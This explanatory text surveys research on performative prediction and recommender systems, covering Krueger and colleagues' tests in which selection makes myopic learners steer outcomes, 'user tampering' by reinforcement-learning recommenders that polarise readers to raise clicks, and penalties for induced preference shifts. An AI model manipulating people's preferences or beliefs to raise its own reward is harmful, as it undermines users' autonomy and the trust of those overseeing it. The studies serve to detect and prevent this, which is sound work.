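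Having power in this sense is different from using it. Suppose we measure the newspaper's power by how far it can move the shortage rate. Starting from a forecast of 60%, it can move the rate by at most 30 points, by announcing 0%. The search for low error moves the rate by only 20 points, in the opposite direction.

Hardt and colleagues prove that training on current data comes within 4LP of the lowest possible performative risk, where L again measures how fast the loss changes with the data. A company with no performative power therefore has nothing to gain from steering and can only optimise against current conditions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a price taker in economics, a firm too small to affect the market price. A company with great power may still gain little from steering, because 4LP is only an upper limit on the gain.

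Competition can also limit a company's power. Hardt and colleagues study a model in which people alter their own data to get a favourable decision, as video makers might do to rank higher. A monopolist's power is limited by how much more its service is worth than the best alternative, and is greatest when the company can tailor its decisions to each person. When two companies offer perfect substitutes, the power of each can fall to zero, assuming people always go to whichever company offers them more.

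Measuring performative power does not require knowing the company's objective. Because P is a maximum, the effect of any single action sets a lower limit on it. Researchers have often measured the effect of swapping the first and second items in a list of recommendations, and Hardt and colleagues propose using that effect. Adding up such effects across users requires assuming that what one viewer sees does not change what another watches.

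### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Stability does not mean the outcome is good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The next model learns from that death as it would from any other. But a model that predicts readmission to hospital may prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so a useful prediction looks like a mistake in the data.

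The forecast that retraining settles on can also depend on the starting forecast. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and savers react to the prediction. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once savers had reacted. Under their formula, retraining that starts at 55% moves down to 10%, and retraining that starts at 65% moves up to 90%. The response around 60% is too strong for the convergence theorem to apply, so more than one forecast can be stable. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score does not favor the outcome in which the bank probably survives.

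Accuracy can be even less of an achievement than this suggests. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who can randomize forecasts can always learn to make predictions that match the outcomes they cause, however abruptly people respond. If an event happens only when its published probability is below 50%, the forecaster could choose at random between 49.9% and 50.1%, and the event would happen about half the time.

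When outcomes are yes-or-no events, such forecasts are also performatively stable. Yet Perdomo proves that they can have the highest performative risk and explain none of the variation in outcomes. In an extreme case, an event happens exactly as often as the forecast says, so every forecast is accurate. A forecast of 50% then has an expected error of 0.25, the worst possible in this case, and retraining that starts there stays there, even though forecasts of 0% and 100% have no error.

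Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, point out that the usual loss functions don't measure whether outcomes are good. For example, US schools use dropout predictions to help at-risk students graduate. Squared error rewards a forecaster for getting the graduation rate right, whatever the rate is. A loss of 1 for each student who fails to graduate and 0 for each who does would reward graduation regardless of the forecast's accuracy. A system trained on realised outcomes may learn to steer under either loss, towards outcomes that match its forecasts under squared error and towards graduation under the second loss.

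### The cost of finding the optimum

The search in the petrol example was easy because it involved choosing only one number, but it still needs a lot of data. Moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.65 lowers the expected error by 0.005, and it would take about 5,000 weeks at each setting for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A jump straight to 1.00 would take about 420 weeks at each setting to detect. A website that makes millions of predictions a day could run either comparison quickly.

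The problem is harder with many weights. A developer sees only the data that the deployed model brings about, so past data are a poor guide to how people would react to a very different model. Kim and Perdomo note that without any assumptions about D(θ), finding the optimum requires trying every candidate model. Small experimental changes can improve a model step by step, but Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is convex. A search that follows the slope may then finish at the wrong end of the range.

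Randomised predictions make the task much easier. Kim and Perdomo assume that a prediction can change a person's outcome but not the features used to predict it. If a developer assigns predictions at random and records the outcomes, ordinary supervised learning can use the same data to find near-optimal decisions for many different losses. In the petrol example, publishing 20% in some weeks and 80% in others would produce shortage rates of 40% and 70%, which is enough to recover the line 0.3 + 0.5θ if we know the relationship is linear. In a school, the same experiment would require deliberately labelling some struggling students as low-risk.

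### Changing people and learning about them

A model's influence also spoils the data from which the next model learns. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) studies a developer who trains a model on a sample, such as a routing app's users in San Francisco, and then releases it to a larger population, such as the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the sample behave as the app predicts, so the model looks accurate, while everyone else does the opposite.

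Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much worse a model can do in the population than in its sample. The limits loosen as more people in the sample react to the predictions. They illustrate the limits with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. They imagine a job centre that assigns training courses according to a model's predicted risk of long unemployment. Within two weeks, the records of 1,816 people, about 3% of the total, had changed in some way.

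The researchers treated those changes as reactions to the predictions and calculated, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error in the population would exceed its training error by at most 0.30. Of this, 0.01 came from ordinary sampling and 0.29 from the 3% whose records had changed. The margin is wide, since error is measured in log loss and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.69.

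They then simulated a centre that gives courses to between 1% and 50% of job seekers and assumed that every course leads to a job. The more people the centre helped, the less it could guarantee about its next model's predictions.

These are worst-case limits, so actual errors could be much smaller. The proofs also require a strongly convex loss, which the researchers acknowledge is restrictive. When a developer has only one sample and both the sample and the population react, the tightest guarantee comes from deploying the original model and using later rounds of data only to estimate how strongly people respond. The researchers advise this instead of the usual habit of retraining whenever data shift.

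## How selection among models can reveal a hidden incentive

Ordinary retraining doesn't reward a model for its influence. But the reward can return, as with the petrol forecasts, if a developer tries several candidate models and keeps whichever scores best after release.

Krueger and colleagues found in tests that this kind of selection can change what models learn, even when each model's training is meant to ignore the future.

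### Incentives that stay hidden

Suppose developers judge a news recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. Half its visitors are sports fans, whose clicks it predicts 90% of the time. The rest read widely, and it predicts their clicks 50% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Its accuracy could rise to 90% without it getting better at predicting anyone's clicks if the visitors who read widely left the site or became sports fans.

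If the wide readers leave, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, which Krueger and colleagues call covariate shift. If they become sports fans instead, the change is in P(y | x), the probability of each response from a given user, and is called concept shift. As evidence that news can change people in this way, Krueger and colleagues cite research in which seeing a fake news story once made people more likely to believe it.

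There is an incentive to cause either shift, because either would raise accuracy. How training works determines whether it reveals that incentive to the recommender. Krueger and colleagues compare the incentive to that of memorising a test set, the examples that developers hold back to measure a model's performance. Memorising them would raise the score, but the model never trains on them, so it doesn't learn to. Similarly, a recommender that gets credit only for predicting the next click gets no credit for affecting who visits next week.

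Hiding an incentive can be useful. A developer who hides the incentive to change users' preferences doesn't need to list all the ways of changing them. But developers may remove a feature of their training procedure without realising that it was hiding an incentive.

A model may fail to act on an incentive even when it is revealed, so behaviour alone seldom shows that an incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should exploit any revealed incentive. In both, the learner can accept a small loss now for a larger gain on the next step, and it passes the test if it declines.

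### The two unit tests

In the supervised test, the model has no inputs and learns only two numbers, its predictions for targets A and B. Target B is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Target A also has mean 0, and its variance is σ², but drops to 0 on any step after the model has predicted more than 0.5 for B. The score is squared error, so predicting 0 for both targets is always best for the present step.

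If σ² is 1, predicting 0 for both A and B gives an expected total error of 2 on every step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected error on B but eliminates the error on A at the next step, so a model that keeps doing this has an expected total error of about 1.25 per step. Gradient descent on the current error doesn't lead to this behavior, because predicting 0 for B minimizes the expected current error on B, and the current error on A doesn't depend on the current prediction for B.

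The reinforcement-learning test is based on the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move and receives these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating in each row, and having cooperated on the previous step adds 1 in each column. A learner that always cooperates therefore earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2.

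With a discount rate γ, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next step's reward by an amount worth γ after discounting, so it is worthwhile when γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the learner is supposed to be myopic, and it passes the test by defecting.

They trained it with Williams's REINFORCE update rule. A single weight sets the probability p of cooperating. As in the example of the two phrasings, the expected update is proportional to p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between the two moves. That difference is −1/2, so the learner moves toward defection. The bonus for past cooperation is equally likely with either present move, so it cancels out on average.

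The learners behaved as this calculation predicts. When Krueger and colleagues trained them individually, they almost always passed both tests.

### What population-based training changed

Krueger and colleagues then kept the rewards and the update rule but added population-based training. This procedure trains many learners in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. Each learner trains separately for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
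2. The procedure ranks the learners by performance.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%.
4. It randomly changes settings such as the learning rate, and the next interval begins.

Engineers use population-based training to find good settings while a model trains. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) explains that the procedure suits reinforcement learning because the data shift during training, and the settings should account for this.

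In the unit tests, the selection process tuned only the learning rate and ranked learners by their reward or error on the last step of the interval. Each learner still trained only on present rewards, yet many now failed. Those that failed cooperated more often than they defected in the prisoner's dilemma, or predicted more than 0.5 for B in the supervised test.

Failures were more common in larger populations. Krueger and colleagues explain that a larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which copying can then spread. The learners' starting weights came from a bell curve, so about 1.4% of learners begin with a probability of cooperating above 90%. A population of 10 has about a 13% chance of containing such a learner, and a population of 100 has about a 76% chance. A population of 1,000 almost certainly contains several.

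Failures were also more common with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying and leave REINFORCE less time to undo the cooperation. If every update equalled its expected value, a learner that starts at 90% cooperation would take about 27 steps to fall to 50% with the highest starting learning rate (1) and about 2,700 steps with the lowest (0.01). Frequent copying can spread the learner's policy long before 2,700 steps have passed.

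Population-based training copies weights, so it can directly preserve a policy that happens to cooperate, and it does so many times in a single run. Many other tuning methods only choose settings, so they can affect the weights only indirectly.

### A longer horizon, or a correlation with the past

One explanation from Krueger and colleagues is that selection works over a longer horizon than the learners' own training. When the interval between rankings lasts several steps, a learner that cooperates just before the final step collects the extra reward of 1 on that step. This reward counts toward the ranking, even though REINFORCE with γ = 0 gives the earlier move no credit for it.

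A further experiment tested this explanation by replacing population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over the whole interval. The learners became cooperative only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, even without population-based training.

But population-based training also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, and a longer horizon can't explain that. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also picks up a correlation between a learner's policy and its situation. A learner that is likely to cooperate now probably cooperated last time as well, so its present reward probably includes the bonus. For a learner with a fixed probability p of cooperating, the average reward is

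p − p/2 − 1/2 = p/2 − 1/2

The term p is the average bonus for having cooperated last time, and p/2 is the average reward lost by cooperating now. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 per step, while one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. So even a score based on one step tends to rank the more cooperative learner higher.

REINFORCE doesn't capture this advantage because it compares two possible moves by the same learner with the same past, while selection compares different learners, each in a situation that its own earlier moves created. The ranking therefore includes the steering term from the previous section, which training on existing conditions leaves out.

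A score from a single step is noisy, though. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* notes that copying replaces unlucky agents with luckier ones, and in this game a defector can be lucky for a while. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that always cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2, and the procedure copies it over one of the others. On the next step the copy earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had cooperated, but the original defector now earns −1/2.

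From then on, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators still earn 0. If the copying continues and no one else switches, the cooperators replace both defectors within a few more steps.

### A myopic learner that cooperates without selection

Krueger and colleagues tested the correlation explanation with Q-learning, using one learner at a time and no selection. In this version, the learner estimates each move's value as the average reward it has received when making that move. It usually chooses the move with the higher estimate but picks at random 10% of the time. With γ = 0, future rewards play no part in the estimates.

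If the learner's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so it would learn to defect. But a learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so its estimate of the reward for cooperating stays near 0. Its occasional defections earn 1/2, which raises its estimate for defecting until the learner switches to defecting. It then earns −1/2 each time it defects again, and the estimate for defecting falls quickly. The estimate for cooperating barely changes because the learner now rarely cooperates, so cooperating soon looks better again.

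In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. In a larger set of 30 runs, ten learners mostly cooperated. The behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But it depended on a special start, in which the researchers gave the learner an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting and set its previous move to cooperation. Without a start of this kind, the learner always learned to defect.

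In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, the economists Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) found the same cycle in two Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other with no memory of past play. They prove that when both learners start with the same estimates, cooperation can last only if they explore at random less often than a certain threshold.

Putting the unit test's rewards into their formulas gives a threshold of about 29%. At 10% exploration, the formulas predict cooperation in about 89% of moves, close to what Krueger and colleagues observed. The match is only suggestive, because the unit test has one learner playing against its own last move.

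Banchio and Mantegazza also prove that learners avoid the cycle if they update their estimates for all moves at the same speed, including moves they rarely make. They show that when sellers use learning algorithms, the cycle can keep prices above the competitive level even if no seller intends to collude.

The cooperation in the unit test counts as learned steering under the cut-path test. If the previous move had no effect on reward, defecting would earn 1/2 more on average and the Q-learner would learn to defect. Setting γ to 0 therefore doesn't always make a learner behave myopically, even when nobody selects among learners.

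### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visits, and more loyal types visit more often. A small neural network learns to predict which article the user will click and puts one article at the top of the page.

The top article then changes that type of user's loyalty in proportion to their interest in the article, which shifts the mix of visitors. It also raises their interest in that type of article, whether or not they click on it.

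The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection, using matched random seeds. Every ten steps, selection replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones. It only copied networks and didn't change any settings.

With selection, recommenders became more accurate, and sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they started. In a typical run, one type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps.

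Some of the extra drift could be a by-product of better predictions. An accurate recommender shows people what they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like it more. Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more drift than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. The comparison isn't conclusive, because drift also raises accuracy by making users easier to predict.

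Farquhar and colleagues came closer to a cut-path test. They re-ran the simulation with 100 random seeds and, in one version, ranked recommenders as if users still had their original interests. The recommenders still trained on real clicks, but they could no longer rank higher by changing users' interests. Interests drifted less than under ordinary selection, with little loss of accuracy, so some of the drift under ordinary selection was learned steering.

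The rest was incidental influence. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users always became more interested in what they saw.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, changing copies after every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the bonus of 1 goes to the next learner to arrive. Because selection ranks learners against each other, helping a rival makes the cooperator less likely to survive. If there are more copies than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next ranking.

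In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without selection. It also kept all the Q-learners from settling into mostly cooperative play. It worked less well in very small populations with frequent copying, where ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, Krueger and colleagues found that context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or extent of the drift under selection, and that without selection it mainly slowed learning. They think the method doesn't suit this environment because the 20 audiences begin identical but diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one may do badly with the next.

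Farquhar and colleagues also point out that swapping reduces the incentive without removing it, because each recommender eventually returns to every audience. In their runs, swapping slowed the drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later it made them more accurate, and they ended up causing more drift, since an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

Context swapping would also be hard to use in many real settings because it assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company could rotate its models among groups of users, but those users may talk to one another. Copies of a system that forecasts a national election would all share one electorate.

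### How far the results reach

The experiments don't show how often selection rewards influence in real products. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifts into the news simulation, which they call "an extremely crude representation of reality". They got similar results across different settings only when the initial mix of users was fairly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. The unit tests also used large populations and frequent copying, whereas a company might compare a handful of models every few weeks, and this weaker selection might leave the incentive hidden.

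More generally, a performance measure doesn't determine behaviour by itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, learners defected without population-based training and often cooperated when it was added, even though the table of rewards and each learner's update rule stayed the same. A developer who checks a training method alone and then adds a selection step has to check the combination as well.

Selection can reward influence in a real system only if the candidate models influence people differently and the developer scores each model on people it has already influenced. A comparison on a fixed set of stored examples doesn't meet the second condition. An A/B test can meet it if each user stays with the same version long enough for it to change them.

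Researchers now apply population methods to language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments with eight learners based on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. Learners that could inherit from one another did better than learners that started with the same settings but trained independently.

If people scored each learner in such a system after talking to it for weeks, the system could end up copying the learner whose influence on those people had raised its score the most.

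## Recommenders that make users easier to satisfy: the simulation studies

The recommenders on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site learned only to predict the next click, and were rewarded for changing their audience only through selection. A developer can also reward this directly by training a recommender with reinforcement learning to raise each user's total engagement over a long period. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe this use of reinforcement learning as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta.

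Total engagement depends on what users want as well as on what they see. A site may have more content for some tastes than for others, and someone who strongly likes one subject may click more than someone mildly interested in many. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender can therefore increase engagement by shifting users toward the tastes that produce more of it.

### What changes with the horizon

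Suppose a reader clicks on 40% of the left-wing articles she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones. Each right-wing article she sees hardens her views and multiplies her click rate on left-wing articles by 1.055. Showing her a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3 now. It also raises her left-wing click rate from 40% to 42.2%, which adds 0.022 expected clicks for every left-wing article she sees afterwards.

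A recommender with a horizon of one step gains nothing by showing her the right-wing article. One with a longer horizon makes up the lost clicks after 14 more left-wing articles. If the feed has no fixed end, showing the right-wing article is worthwhile once the discount rate γ is above about 0.93. Over a session of 30 articles, showing only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average, while showing 11 right-wing articles followed by 19 left-wing ones gets about 14.8.

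In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case, in which a user can have one of two sets of preferences and can move from the first to the second but not back. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the move than it ever could without the move, then causing the move is the best policy over a long enough horizon.

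Extending a recommender's horizon from the next click to the following months can also remove its incentive to recommend clickbait, which earns a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But in their 2023 paper on manipulation, they warn that manipulation over long horizons would probably be harder to detect and measure.

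### User tampering

The numbers for the left-wing reader come from a simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call it "user tampering" when a recommender manipulates people's opinions, preferences or beliefs through its recommendations, as part of a policy for increasing long-term engagement.

They start with a causal influence diagram, a drawing in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it can affect. The simplest version contains the record of recent recommendations and clicks, the next recommendation, and the reward. They then give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely to click on an article about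 federal politics, even though their records are identical. To account for this difference, the diagram needs another variable for the user's preferences, which the recommender cannot observe.

With preferences in the diagram, a recommendation can affect reward in two ways. The user may simply click on the article, as the designer intends, or the recommendation may work through her preferences:

recommendation → later preferences → later clicks → later reward

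Evans and Kasirzadeh call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can increase its reward along this second path. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make through the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. This definition is very close to the cut-path test.

Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 for each click. There are five kinds of user:

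| User | Clicks on left-wing articles | Clicks on centrist articles | Clicks on right-wing articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, her click rate for her own side rises by 1% to 10% of its current value, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they call the rule a significant simplification.

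The researchers trained the recommender by Q-learning with γ = 0.999. It could see only how many articles from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. Industry would use versions of Q-learning based on neural networks, but they chose the basic method because it provably converges toward the best policy.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender tried out centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them, and then it mostly showed left-wing articles until the end. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same pattern with four users who had not appeared in training. The centrist user, whom no article could polarise, received a mix that matched her initial tastes.

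Evans and Kasirzadeh did not train the comparison recommender their definition describes. But the middle phase is hard to explain without user tampering. If articles had no effect on preferences, showing right-wing articles to a user already identified as left-wing would only lose clicks.

However, the researchers found that this strategy earned only about as many clicks as a crude policy that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks to the source with the best click rate so far. For the strong-left user, a rough calculation gives 11 to 12 clicks under either policy. The crude policy starts serving left-wing articles earlier, and the three or so right-wing articles in its random phase have already polarised her a little.

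Evans and Kasirzadeh find this similarity worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy even though a much less polarising one performed about as well. The similarity also means that a developer in this simulated world could have given up the polarising strategy with almost no loss in performance.

They conclude that commercially viable recommenders built entirely on reinforcement learning can hardly avoid making user tampering learnable. A platform would have to stop rewarding observable engagement or stop planning ahead, and they think neither is realistic for a company that has chosen reinforcement learning. This conclusion is only about what a recommender could learn, and the diagram doesn't show how much reward it would gain by changing users' preferences.

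### Why fixes for reward tampering do not carry over

Everitt and colleagues suggest that a social media algorithm that influences users' emotions to get more likes would be tampering with its reward process. Evans and Kasirzadeh argue that the fixes Everitt and colleagues propose for such tampering do not work for recommenders.

In one version of the diamond example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can step on a tile that changes its reward function to reward rocks as well as diamonds. One fix is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. Another is to have it treat the user's feedback as evidence about a fixed goal. A third is to have it use the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed some fixed, safe policy.

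Judging plans by the current reward function makes no difference to the news recommender, because its reward function stays at one point per click even after a reader becomes more partisan. The recommender has changed how readily she clicks, which is part of its environment. Evans and Kasirzadeh call this "transition tampering" because the system alters how the world responds to its actions.

The fixes also assume that whatever they protect is "private", meaning that it does not directly affect the state of the environment. Preferences cannot be private in this sense, because they produce the clicks that make up the recommender's record. A designer could remove the clicks from the record, but then the recommender could not use the results of its earlier recommendations to plan later ones. Treating feedback as evidence about a fixed goal is also a problem, because the recommendations change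 the user's preferences.

This argument applies to recommenders that are rewarded for clicks. If a developer can estimate users' preferences and include them in the reward, the developer can use something like the safe-policy fix. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method works roughly this way.

### Predicting preference shifts before deployment

In their simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites. At each step the recommender shows a slate, which is a mix of content, and the user picks one item. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

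(share of x in the slate) × exp(β × engagement with x)

The higher β is, the more consistently users pick what they like. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's taste, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. If the slate were an even mix of all content, average engagement would be about 0.45 for a user at 80° and about 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender would therefore do best with users at 270°, but users start at around 130°, much closer to 80°.

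Users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. Users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they drift toward tastes that such slates would satisfy. They also give weight to their current tastes, which slows the drift.

The researchers trained their prediction model only on slates and choices, because a real platform can record these but cannot observe tastes. They generated 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each with a mixture of recommendation policies, using 7,500 for training and the rest for testing.

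The model is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in chatbots. It takes a user's history as input and outputs a probability distribution over her tastes at the next step. The choice formula above converts this distribution into a prediction of what she will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the picks users actually made.

To forecast a new recommender's effects, the researchers let it choose a slate, and then they draw a simulated choice from the network's prediction, add the slate and choice to the history, and repeat. Before anyone uses the recommender, they can average many runs to get the expected change in tastes.

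On held-out data, the network predicted tastes almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change. It also closely reproduced how tastes would drift under random recommendations, though half of its training data came from a policy fairly similar to random.

The method requires the developer to assume a formula for how users choose, because otherwise too many combinations of tastes and habits could explain the same choices. In the tests, a moderately wrong formula did little harm. A less accurate one gave worse results, but it also predicted users' choices less well, which a developer could notice.

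### The penalty and its results

Carroll and colleagues penalise the recommender for departing from two baselines that they consider fairly safe, and do not try to define a harmful preference shift. One baseline is the user's initial taste. The other is the taste she would have developed under random recommendations, which they call a "natural preference shift".

For each baseline, the penalty is the user's engagement with the items she picked, minus the engagement those items would have given someone with the baseline taste. Subtracting the two penalties from ordinary engagement gives, apart from the choice of weights, a sum of three terms:

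engagement under current taste + engagement under initial taste + engagement under taste after random recommendations

The three terms have equal weight, so the penalty applies to showing content that the user would have liked less if their tastes hadn't changed, not to the change itself.

They trained myopic recommenders with γ = 0 and long-horizon recommenders with γ = 0.99, each with and without the penalty. The table gives average totals over 1,000 trajectories, and rounding causes small differences in the sums.

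| Yardstick | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Engagement under initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Engagement under taste after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. People whose tastes had developed under random recommendations would, on balance, have disliked what these users picked.

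Much of the shift is probably learned steering, although Carroll and colleagues did not run a cut-path test, which would have meant training a long-horizon recommender on users with fixed tastes. A user who stayed at 130° would have an engagement of about −0.77 with content at 270°, so training would not favor recommending that content unless doing so could change her tastes.

The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. It received no credit for their later tastes, so this influence was probably incidental. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy (2024) analysed a recommender that treats users' tastes as fixed when they actually drift toward what it shows. This recommender can polarise its users, especially if it mostly exploits what it has learned about them instead of exploring.

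With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept tastes much closer to both baselines, and its sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The sum favours the penalised recommender as a measure of success, because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise it. Its engagement under current taste fell by 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic recommender. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it could matter to a company that depends on engagement.

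These results come from training and scoring the recommenders on the simulated users themselves. A real developer would have to rely on the learned prediction model instead. A penalised long-horizon recommender trained on that model and scored on the simulated users had a sum of 15.52, almost as high as when it was trained on those users directly.

The learned model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's sum at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33, and engagement under the random-recommendation taste at 2.05, when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so a developer could use it to compare the two, but its scores would be a poor basis for declaring either of them safe.

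### Are random recommendations natural?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare users with people who could see all the available content and had full control over how their preferences developed. Nobody can collect such data, so they approximate it with random recommendations, which at least follow no strategy.

Random content can still change people's opinions. *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła et al., 2019) models people whose opinions move toward messages they agree with and away from messages they dislike. It proves that if everyone receives the same sequence of random messages, any two people almost surely end up with nearly identical or nearly opposite opinions.

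A penalty that uses random recommendations as its baseline could mislead a developer, because it would count some polarisation as natural. In the news simulation, random recommendations would show the strong-left reader about ten right-wing articles in a session of 30, which would raise her click rate on left-wing articles from 40% to about 68%. The baseline also depends on the catalogue, since random picks from a site full of gambling videos would mostly be gambling videos.

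The penalty can also block changes that users would welcome. Suppose a user mildly likes pop music, and each pop song gets an engagement of 0.5 under all three tastes. She was indifferent to jazz at first and would have stayed indifferent under random recommendations, but after some exposure she would come to love it, with an engagement of 0.9. A jazz song then scores 0.9 in total and a pop song 1.5, so the penalised recommender keeps playing pop. It would also tend not to help someone develop an interest in a difficult subject.

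Research on unintended side effects of AI systems has found related problems with both kinds of baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent penalized for any irreversible departure from the starting state, so it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry person from eating it. A recommender penalized for departures from a user's initial tastes might similarly resist a change that began elsewhere in the user's life.

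If the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, the agent may undo its own good work. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt, then puts it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing is not always a safe baseline policy.

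Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines will sometimes penalise harmless recommenders, and that a system should not try to keep preferences fixed. They combine several imperfect measures as a hedge. They criticise both baselines further in their 2024 paper, as a later section on training objectives explains.

### Users whose tastes move by design

The main limitation of both studies is that the researchers programmed the users' tastes to respond to recommendations. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement-learning system would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting would be like this. The experiments therefore show that a recommender can find and use an opportunity to change users' preferences when one exists, but not how often real users provide one.

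The simulated users also cannot leave. The news readers stay for all 30 articles, including a long run that they mostly ignore, and the users on the circle must pick something from every slate. If disappointed users could close the app, the recommender would lose more reward by moving them through a period of unwelcome content.

A different assumption about users can reverse what the recommender should do. In the news simulation, opposing content strengthens a reader's existing taste. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes instead that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. A recommender can then get almost the highest possible engagement by repeating any item the user already likes a little. With a moderate response to each showing (a step size of 0.1 in the paper's formula), a liking of 0.2 on a scale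 up to 1 rises to 0.96 after 30 showings.

High engagement is easy to achieve in this model, so Dean and Morgenstern turn to keeping preferences steady. They design a recommender that varies what it shows a user so that her tastes stay approximately the same. This works if the catalogue is varied enough and the recommender can learn her initial tastes from her reactions.

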